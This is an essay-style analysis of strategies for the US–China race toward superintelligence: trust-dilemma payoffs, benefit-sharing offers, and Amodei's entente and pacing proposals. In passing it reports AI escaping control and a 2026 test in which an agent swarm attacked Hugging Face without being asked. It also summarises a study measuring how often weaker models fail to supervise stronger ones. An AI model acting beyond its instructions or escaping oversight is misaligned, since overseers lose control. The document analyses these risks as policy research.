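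An American project is then in trouble whether or not it can keep its secrets. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If they can't, China may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but they reject this because the United States would then have nobody to race against. China might not know how close the Americans are, but that is unlikely because a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips is hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

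They dismiss the first escape too quickly. An American who favors racing could reply that China doesn't yet see how important AI is but soon will, so the time to get ahead is now. Aschenbrenner says nearly this. The plan gambles on finishing before Beijing notices, and a public campaign for an American Manhattan Project makes that less likely.

The assumption that superintelligence could overwhelm every other military and AI system also makes losing control of it more likely and more serious. To have that advantage, it would have to arrive very suddenly, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. A machine that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably defeat the American one too. The few officials or executives in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

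Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A state should therefore hold back whenever *q* is above one ninth, which requires very little trust in its rival.

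The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning alone. Someone who thinks winning alone would be nearly as good as peace might put it at 9, and then *q* has to be above one half. If winning alone is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. So the argument should persuade people who fear superintelligence even in friendly hands, but it will be less persuasive to those who are confident that their own government would control it and use it well.

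In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence will escape control, and a 20 percent chance that, if it holds off, China will build one with equally bad results. A government that cares only about survival would build its own, but it would wait if inspections brought the risk from China below 10 percent.

### Contain and verify

Steven Adler's alternative keeps the aim of containment but applies it to both countries. He argues that a good outcome for America might require "stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of AI capability", and that China has the same interest in stopping the United States. His alternative also requires verification, which he calls "verifiably yielding". The United States must be confident that China is no longer trying to build powerful AI, since China might otherwise overtake it later or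 lose control of a system while hurrying to catch up.

Adler thinks China might yield only to a dominant American lead, and that such a lead is far from assured. He also says that researchers have barely studied how one country could prove to another that it isn't building powerful AI. But a leading country would need these methods even if it won the race, to check that its rival had given up, so it may as well develop them now and try for an agreement first.

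Under mutual containment, the rival gets to inspect the leader. In Barnett's plan, if nobody trusted the monitoring equipment, each country might have to switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, possibly at military sites. The agreement would also have to come before either side had built the system it was meant to prevent, because Barnett doubts that a government could ever verify that its rival had deleted every copy of a finished model, even though it can count the rival's data centres. If the United States won first and then offered mutual containment, China would have to trust that the United States had deleted the winning system.

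## Offering rivals a share of the benefits

Aschenbrenner would rather give China a reason to show restraint than force it to. In one paragraph of *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States offer China and other US adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules. It would make this offer only "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He hopes the deal would prevent a standoff or a last attempt to sabotage Western projects.

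### The terms

Aschenbrenner doesn't say to whom the victory has to be clear. The United States might know from secret tests months before China did, but an offer meant to prevent an attack has to reach China while it can still attack. China would be most tempted to sabotage American computing clusters once it knew it was losing, so the United States would have to make its offer and win China's trust at about that time.

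Aschenbrenner also doesn't define noninterference. China would presumably want the United States to promise not to try to overthrow the Communist Party. It might also expect the promise to cover Taiwan, which it considers an internal affair. And the promise conflicts with the rest of the deal, because the United States could hardly check that nobody in China was building superintelligence without inspecting or spying on Chinese data centres. Aschenbrenner has a principled reason to leave other countries alone. He says he doesn't know which values are right and hopes for a world that lets "radically different values flourish". But he also wants the United States to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and a Chinese official who read the whole essay would probably give more weight to that goal.

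The "peaceful benefits" could range from new medicines to a large share of economic growth. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two economies start equal and grow at 30 and 5 percent a year, the first will be about eight and a half times as large as the second after ten years. A share big enough to stop China from falling behind would therefore be enormous, and much of it, such as robot factories, would have military uses. Medicines would be safe to give and very welcome, but they wouldn't change the balance of power that China fears.

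In exchange, China would give up superintelligence while America kept it. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether the safety rules would bind the United States too, or who would decide whether someone had broken them.

### Why he would wait

Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would collapse because states could easily cheat and would gain a great deal by it. He argues in a footnote that an AI treaty would resemble total nuclear disarmament, at least if a few months' lead is decisive. If every state had scrapped its nuclear weapons, the first to rebuild a few could have overpowered the rest. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme.

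This is a serious problem for any treaty that requires both countries to stop but relies on trust. But China would have the same problem with his deal. The agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side could survive the other's cheating. After an American victory, only the United States could survive the other's cheating, so the deal would be stable mainly because China could do nothing about it.

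He also argues from history. He says that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation and backed the bargain with military power, and that no other approach has been shown to work. But that bargain worked mostly with allies and with states that had little interest in a bomb, while the Soviet Union and China kept their nuclear weapons. Chinese officials may also find the precedent unattractive. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, recounts a meeting in Beijing at which the American writer brought up the decade of work towards nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and his Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

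China Books Review's *Before parity* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War, that Beijing won't talk credibly about controlling AI until its capabilities are comparable to America's. Stalin's refusal in 1946 and the agreements of 1972 fit this view fairly well. If the view is right, a larger American lead would delay the deal.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead so that the United States has time to be careful. Developers may need to use up part of that lead while AI is improving fastest, for example by pausing for six months to get better evidence that a system is safe. They could also move a large fraction of their computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He thinks this is possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one, because a government that close to losing would race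 ahead whatever the danger.

The present lead is about six to nine months, which is much closer to two months than to two years. China Books Review reports that Anthropic's founder expects Chinese and open-source developers to match the company's Mythos model within six to twelve months. A six-month pause would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but at most three months of the present one.

Moving computing power to safety uses up the lead more slowly. If a developer diverts a third of its computing power and its progress slows by a third, it makes 12 months of progress in 18 months and loses six months of its lead. The diverted third was probably contributing less than the rest, in which case the loss would be smaller.

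Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss a conflict between the deal and the safety work, which both depend on the American lead. In his plan, China negotiates because it can see that it has lost. If the United States then pauses for safety, China has reason to think it might still win. A joint pause would avoid this because neither country would fall behind, but it would require the kind of early agreement he calls fanciful.

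### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, published a month after Aschenbrenner's essay, suggests an offer that doesn't depend on anyone having won. The title refers to Atoms for Peace. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their present control of the chip supply chain, of which they contribute more than 90 percent by value. Members would make three commitments:

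- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent global catastrophes.
- Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in poorer countries.
- They would coordinate export controls and security to stop non-members from building high-risk systems.

The benefits compensate members for accepting regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those members. An international body would set standards, governments would write them into their own laws, and inspectors and fellow members would check the results. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. Amodei would likewise offer benefits to states that join a coalition of democracies.

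The plan suits countries that have no frontier programme to give up. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but he admits that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. He also thinks the plan works best when private companies do most of the development, since governments find it harder to regulate their own projects. The government-run project that Aschenbrenner expects would therefore be a poor foundation for the plan.

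Others have suggested that states share the benefits of AI before any of them wins a lead, as a substitute for national programmes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could give states legitimate access to powerful AI and so reduce instability between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions pooled resources that would let countries benefit without each paying for a fully independent programme.

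Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they reject the idea that the benefits belong to the leader. One of their examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died for lack of them. If they are right, a leader shouldn't use a life-saving medicine as payment for nonproliferation or withhold it as a punishment. Giving up those options would take away some of its bargaining power. But their argument from human rights, one of five they offer, weakens once people's basic needs are met, so it gives much less support to a claim on, say, the newest coding model.

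### What a leader can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things a leader could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. In a bargain between rivals, the leader could also offer products made with AI and control over how it uses AI. These options differ mainly in what the recipient would keep if the leader later stopped sharing.

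| What the leader shares | Example | What the recipient keeps if sharing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medicines, power plant designs | Whatever it has received or learned to make |
| Model access | Use of a model on the leader's servers | Past results only |
| Rented computing power | Time on chips in the leader's cloud | Past results only |
| Delivered computing power | Chips in the recipient's data centres | The chips, until they are obsolete |
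| Income | Cash payments or dividends | Money already paid |
| Control | A vote or veto on how models are used | Anything it can still physically block |

Giving rivals access to a model leaves the leader the most leverage. The leader can offer an older model, filter its answers, monitor its users, slow it down or switch it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which comes to depend on such a model for its economy and public services would be vulnerable to threats. They also describe a more cynical method, in which the leader restricts a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions. If the leader hands over the model's weights instead, it loses all this leverage because it can't recall them.

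A cloud provider can also adjust or withdraw rented computing power at any time, and can try to check that customers aren't training dangerous models. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. That may appeal to a country that could never have afforded a frontier programme, but a rival would more likely see it as a reason to keep its own chips.

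Cash is more flexible for the recipient, who can spend it on hospitals or missiles. If the leader objects to how the money is used, it can only stop future payments. Large cash transfers are also politically difficult. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. A legislature that won't pay that much to poor countries is unlikely to pay far more to a defeated rival.

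Sharing control reduces the leader's leverage because the recipient gains some power over the leader. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues for sharing some control with rivals anyway. A state that fears for its survival would probably value a veto over military uses of superintelligence more than any amount of medicine.

### A payment the leader can stop

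A rival might refuse even a generous offer because the leader could later withdraw it. Suppose the rival's own AI programme brings it 8 units of benefit a year, and the leader promises 10 a year if the rival closes the programme. The leader could stop sharing at any time, and the rival would then get nothing for the four years it would take to rebuild.

Every year that the leader pays, the rival is 2 units better off than if it had refused. If the leader stops, the rival goes without its 8 units for four years and loses 32, so it needs 16 years of payments to make up for one broken promise. Assuming the chance of a break is the same every year, the rival should accept only if it thinks that chance is below one in 16, or about 23 percent over a four-year presidential term. China might well estimate a higher chance, because the United States left the Iran agreement less than three years after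 signing it.

The leader could also keep the deal but reduce the payments. Before closing its programme, the rival would refuse anything under 8 units a year. Afterwards, leaving the deal would bring it nothing for four years and then 8 units a year, a total of 48 over ten years. If the leader cut the annual payment from 10 units to 5, the rival would still do slightly better by staying, because it would receive 50 over the same period.

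Four years is probably an optimistic estimate of the rival's setback. If AI research speeds itself up, a programme that restarts four years late may never catch up, and then no number of years of shared benefits would make up for the loss.

### Making the offer harder to withdraw

The leader could deliver the benefits in advance. If it always stays two years ahead, the rival has 20 units in hand when deliveries stop, so it would lose 12 units instead of 32 if the leader broke the deal. The rival could then accept a one-in-six risk of that each year. This works with cash or chips but not with model access, which cannot be stored. Advance delivery would also protect a dishonest rival. If the rival took the 20 units and secretly restarted its programme, the leader would lose them. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state defect and "still walk away with shared assets". Delivering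 the assets in stages, as the rival closes its sites, would limit what either side could lose at once, and a neutral party could hold some of them in escrow.

The rival could also shut its programme down without dismantling it. If it could restart in one year, it would lose only 8 units from a broken promise, and it could accept a one-in-four risk that the leader would break its word. But the leader would then have only a year's warning, about as much as American officials thought the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave them.

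Joint ownership would give other countries a more permanent claim to the benefits. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a project run by several countries would be more likely than an American one to produce a formal agreement on sharing benefits. Such a project would also limit any one country's power, and might have a larger lead because its members would pool their resources. It would be modeled on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. But only a small group of democracies would found the AI project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and China would not be a member. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that non-members benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal model weights, race or threaten war.

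Technical control might reassure a rival more than a minority vote would. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests dividing encrypted pieces of a model's weights among the founding members. If China held a piece and the model couldn't run without it, China would have a veto that the next American president couldn't cancel. The United States would need Chinese consent to use its best model, even in an emergency. China would still have to trust that nobody had kept a complete copy.

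Letting rivals own shares is a weaker form of the same idea. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* discusses a model in which people and governments around the world could invest in AI developers. Shares pay dividends without transferring technology, but their value depends on the leader's courts and regulators. Governments can also freeze foreign-owned assets, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

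Chips on the rival's own soil are harder to take back. A stock large enough to run a finished model, but too small to train a better one, would let the rival keep using AI after a break with the leader, provided it also had the model's weights. The rival could then also remove the model's safeguards and copy it as often as it liked. The leader could build a remote shut-off into the chips to prevent misuse, but then the rival would be as dependent as before. CNAS's plan for data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia includes safeguards to stop even these American partners from overtaking the United States in computing power.

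An agreement among several countries may also allow stronger guarantees than one state can give alone, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests.

### How China might respond

An offer made after victory is hard to tell apart from an ultimatum. Aschenbrenner could reply that the terms matter more than the timing, and that peace with a share of the benefits is better for China than conquest or war. Dennis and colleagues also think an extremely dominant United States might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would preserve their basic economic and security interests. That would be better than offering nothing, but a country that strong could change the terms whenever it liked.

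China may not wait for the offer. In *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, writes that China and Russia would probably take military action before letting the United States become a permanent hegemon. Aschenbrenner's deal depends on China understanding that it has lost, so he can't easily reply that governments will doubt superintelligence until they see it.

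The United States could reduce the danger of a Chinese attack by publishing its terms for sharing the benefits now. China would then have something to lose by attacking, and other countries could hold Washington to those terms. But a state that expects payment for closing its programme may build a bigger one to raise the price, and an early offer would also amount to announcing that the United States intends to win. Even so, it seems better to make the offer while China can still refuse than to have China first hear of it when deciding whether to attack.

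Sharing could also help the rival catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap, improving the weaker side's chances and drawing it into a race it would otherwise have skipped. The leader can respond by choosing carefully what to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, which Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt.

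But the benefits that are safest to give may not be the ones China wants. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to an article the Carnegie Endowment published in May 2026. The article argues that the United States should refuse to trade chips for Chinese safety commitments in 2026, as it did in 2024.

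Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him and objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation. His terms are milder than Aschenbrenner's, but China would still have to accept tighter limits than the US, and it has little reason to do so while it is this close behind.

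## Keeping the lead until rival regimes change

If China refuses any deal that leaves it behind, the United States could stay ahead and wait for a Chinese government that thinks differently. The best-known version of this idea is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and for poor countries, and the strategy takes up a few paragraphs near the end.

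A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union broke up.

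He treated how those adversaries govern their own people as a separate problem, since dictators could lose the contest between states and still rule at home. He expected AI to help here too, though slowly. He argued that healthier and better-educated people tend to want more say in how they live, and that democracies could use their AI to offer information that dictators could not block. He imagined every dissident having an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, one of the organisers who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000. He said the fight would be long and might not be won.

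### What changed by late 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei sounds more alarmed. He warns that AI could let a dictator field drone armies and monitor every conversation without relying on human enforcers, who sometimes balk at cruel orders. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and says that a coalition with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also mentions the view that people can't accept autocracy anywhere once powerful AI exists, but doesn't quite endorse it.

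Amodei would bar democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* interprets him as accepting the same tools against foreign autocracies. In 2024 he thought democracies probably wouldn't need propaganda, only a way to counter attacks and get information through.

The January essay also called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would keep going and nobody could make them stop. It argued that democracies could at most deny autocracies chips for a few years, then use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

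Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. In the paper's good scenario for 2028, American models are that far ahead and the lead is growing. In its bad scenario, Chinese models trail by a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling cheap systems abroad.

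Like Adler, Anthropic denies that this competition has a finish line. It calls the lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states, and thinks talks on safety go best when America is far ahead. That is a more modest aim than an "eternal 1991," in which democracies keep the upper hand permanently. But Anthropic doesn't explain when the United States could safely stop trying to stay ahead, and without a finish line there may be no such time. It also says it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, but that assurance does not extend to the Communist Party.

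*Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition again in June. Amodei wrote that members would share chips freely, defend one another and deny the supply chain to outsiders. Countries that weren't natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally, he wrote, the whole world would join, but if it didn't, the democracies would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the remaining regimes.

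The largest change came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and he pointed to a test in July in which a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limiting the pace of progress among democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify their compliance. In January he hadn't seen how anyone could persuade those governments to stop.

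Amodei hasn't changed his mind about the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September plan still included restrictions on chips for China and protection against model theft. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also wants to stop China from using foreign data centres remotely. He now wants to negotiate with Beijing, but only while China is behind.

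### How a lead might change a government

A lead in AI doesn't by itself change who governs China, but Amodei's writings suggest several ways it might help. The democracies could set an attractive example, make other countries depend on them economically, get information past the censors, or put hostile regimes under military pressure. The West tried all of these against the Soviet Union, so the scholarship on why Soviet rule ended is probably the best available evidence on whether they work.

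The Western example did matter. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the prosperity of postwar capitalism destroyed the Soviet claim to offer something better. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) follows the Soviet scholars and officials who read Western books, travelled abroad and later advised Gorbachev. But these people took about thirty years to gain influence, and the Soviet economy was visibly falling behind. China's income per person, by contrast, has grown more than tenfold in dollars since 2001. The democracies may also set a poor example if AI puts many of their citizens out of work, which Amodei considers a real danger.

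Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic policy just after the Soviet collapse, makes the best case for economic dependence in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007). The Soviet Union couldn't feed its cities without imported grain, and it paid for the grain largely with oil. When the oil price fell in 1986, the country borrowed from the West instead. Gaidar argues that by the end of the decade the government needed Western loans too much to risk using force on a large scale in Eastern Europe or the Baltic republics.

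Amodei's coalition would have trouble repeating this, because it can't threaten to cut off chips that it has already stopped selling. Withholding chips may still do a lot of damage. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But harming a rival doesn't make it dependent on the coalition, and isolated governments can last a long time. By 2025, Cuba's Communist government had survived more than sixty years of American embargo.

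In the 1980s about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio in a typical week, according to audience research in Eugene Parta's *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007). But Gorbachev probably did more to inform them than any foreign broadcaster, because he relaxed censorship.

Foreign media can even help a dictatorship. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden, who mostly couldn't. The people with Western television were more satisfied with Communist rule, apparently because the entertainment made life more bearable.

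In an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave some of the students free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and the rest spent hardly any time on foreign news. But when the researchers also temporarily rewarded students for reading foreign news, the students kept reading it after the rewards ended and became more critical of their government. This partly supports Amodei's idea of a persuasive AI adviser, which might create the interest in foreign news that access alone did not. Such an adviser would be awkward for Anthropic, though, because an American AI service that Beijing couldn't block would also be available to the Chinese laboratories that want to distill it.

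Scholars disagree most about the effect of pressure. In an earlier article, *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Brooks and Wohlforth argued that Soviet decline and the growing cost of staying outside the world economy left Moscow with few alternatives to retreat. In *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), Archie Brown gives more weight to Gorbachev himself, since the rest of the Politburo faced the same problems in 1985 and had no intention of doing what he did. Kotkin also thinks the system could have lasted much longer without Gorbachev's reforms.

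George Kennan predicted in 1947 that containment would lead to "the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power", but in 1992 he wrote that Cold War extremism had delayed rather than hastened the change in the Soviet Union. One can safely credit pressure only with giving Soviet leaders a reason to try something new. They then picked a reformer without knowing how far he would go.

Amodei's strategy would also remove two conditions that helped in 1991. Gorbachev could relax his control partly because nuclear weapons protected the country. Amodei doubts that a nuclear deterrent would hold against powerful AI, and a Chinese leader who shared that doubt would find it much harder to do the same. The other condition was that soldiers could refuse orders. When hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.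 Amodei's main fear about AI and dictatorship is that AI will replace the people who could refuse such orders.

If he is right about that, the strategy has to work before the rival government gets AI good enough to control its population, which may be well short of the best in the world. In Anthropic's good scenario, China gets the American capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. The Soviet Union lasted 44 years after Kennan's article. Unless the Chinese Communist Party loses power within a year or two of the American breakthrough, it will probably be able to make itself very hard to remove, and the coalition will have to contain it indefinitely. Anthropic expects the American lead to be growing by then, but that would only delay this outcome.

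### The hope that trade would liberalise China

The United States has already tried waiting for China to change. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton argued that China would import economic freedom along with American goods if it joined the World Trade Organization. He joked that trying to control the internet was like nailing Jello to the wall. The economist Henry Rowen had predicted in 1996 that China would become a democracy around 2015.

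China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and grew much richer, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power and censored the internet quite successfully. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. That year Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials, wrote in *The China Reckoning* that American hopes of opening up China had repeatedly failed. Alastair Iain Johnston replied in 2019 that most American officials had never expected trade to make China democratic and had wanted other things from engagement, some of which they got.

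Even if Johnston is right about the officials, China is a bad case for part of Amodei's argument, the theory that better living standards bring democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that wealth helps existing democracies survive but doesn't make dictatorships more likely to become democratic. Other political scientists have disputed this finding, but it fits China, which has so far grown richer without becoming democratic.

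Amodei could fairly reply that China received the benefits of trade without political conditions, whereas his coalition would ask for something first. The United States did try conditions briefly. In May 1993 Clinton made the renewal of China's normal trading status depend on progress in human rights. A year later he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress but renewed the status anyway, under pressure from American companies that feared losing the market. A coalition that controlled the best AI would have more to offer than normal tariffs, but its companies would also have more sales to lose. Amodei complains that there is so much money in AI that even simple measures like chip controls are politically difficult.

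### Peaceful evolution

The Chinese Communist Party has expected something like the entente strategy since the 1950s. Late in that decade, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of encouraging peaceful change inside Communist countries. In November 1959, Mao Zedong circulated translations of these speeches among his colleagues and warned them that the Americans meant to corrupt China from within. The party calls this danger "peaceful evolution". After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Deng Xiaoping said that Western countries were fighting a world war without gunsmoke to bring about peaceful evolution.

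The Soviet collapse made the Chinese Communist Party take the threat even more seriously. David Shambaugh's *China's Communist Party* (2008) describes how Chinese institutes spent years studying the causes of the collapse. In a speech in December 2012, soon after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping reportedly said that the Soviet party had lost its convictions and its control of the army, and that nobody had been man enough to resist. In April 2013, the party issued a directive, known as Document No. 9, telling officials to oppose constitutional democracy, Western ideas of journalism and several other "perils".

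China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse that Amodei hopes to repeat, and many of them concluded that political reform was the mistake. If they expected the United States to undermine them, they would probably tighten censorship and policing, keep American AI out, and spend even more on catching up. They would probably also refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, as Stalin did with his atomic plants.

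The Chinese public might gain a great deal if China joined the coalition, but the decision would rest with the party's leaders, who could lose their power or their freedom by accepting the terms. Gorbachev lost his office when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Milošević died in a cell in The Hague.

Even Amodei's milder September proposal was poorly received. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate with people who describe it as authoritarian and a "grave danger". The proposal's terms may be a bigger obstacle than its language. Salib (2026), in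 *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan would do that, because the export controls would stay in force during the talks.

The hope for regime change also rules out the noninterference that Aschenbrenner would promise China. Washington can't credibly promise to leave the Communist Party alone while its intelligence services try to weaken the party from the inside. In June, Amodei wrote that each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, but this protects only members, who must first renounce AI-powered repression. Beijing considers much of its surveillance ordinary domestic security.

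Amodei could remove the conflict by giving up on changing regimes and asking only that China not attack or coerce other countries. His proposals since September move in this direction, because coordinating with authoritarian governments assumes that they will still be in power. But Chinese officials can also read his January essay, and they remember that after 1991 the United States went beyond the limits Russia had hoped for. No promise from Amodei would bind an American president.

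### The race itself

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy within days of its publication in his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because nobody knows how to control such a system. If the democracies build it first, they will be the first to lose control of it, and they will never use their military superiority or share the benefits. He thinks people are much closer to building these systems than to controlling them.

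In 2025 Tegmark and several colleagues tried to measure part of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, then calculated how often supervision would succeed as the gap in ability grew. They measured the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91 percent against the weaker player. At a 400-point gap, supervision succeeded about 52 percent of the time in the debate and much less often in the other games. Developers can combine supervision with other safeguards, so these figures aren't an estimate of the chance of disaster, but they are discouraging for plans to control a superintelligence with slightly weaker AI.

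Tegmark wants each country to set binding safety standards for its own AI companies, as governments already do for drugs and aircraft. A company would have to show that it could keep a powerful AI system under control before building it. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. He also expects them to then press other countries to follow.

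In January, Amodei answered this kind of proposal by arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone will build it anyway, and that nobody can enforce restraint on autocracies. He also thinks developers can make the risk very small by working carefully. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic gives others a reason to race by racing to superintelligence itself. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises a similar plan for AI companies to build dangerous AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. He finds it more thoughtful than open calls for American domination, but thinks the two are nearly the same in practice.

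By September, Amodei had conceded part of Tegmark's argument. He wrote that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to control it, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He defends his earlier opposition to a pause by arguing that today's models can teach researchers about these dangers, while the models of 2023 were too weak to teach them much. This is a reasonable explanation of his timing, but it doesn't answer Tegmark's question of what happens if the leader still can't control its AI when the extra time runs out.

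The lead may also be too short for the strategy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how large the lead must be and how long it must last. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate from November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even 12 months would only be the bottom of the range Anthropic wants by 2028. In June Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but nobody expects a lead that long.

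Anthropic replies that China has stayed this close only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It cites a study estimating that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. American laboratories could then run many more experiments, so their lead should grow. This is plausible, but the policy depends on governments that have been slow to act. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to control remote access to American chips, but the Senate still hadn't passed the bill by May.

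Slowing down for safety would also use up the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei acknowledges this. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to develop its successors. If each wait delayed the next generation of models by that long and China didn't wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations. The real loss would be smaller, since other research would continue. Anthropic has already delayed the training of its next model by six weeks, which is an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

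Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but the present lead is a year at most. Getting that much time without falling behind would require either the larger lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 or an agreement with Beijing, and that agreement would have to be with the current government.

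## Promising restraint: the 2026 proposal by Patell and Guest

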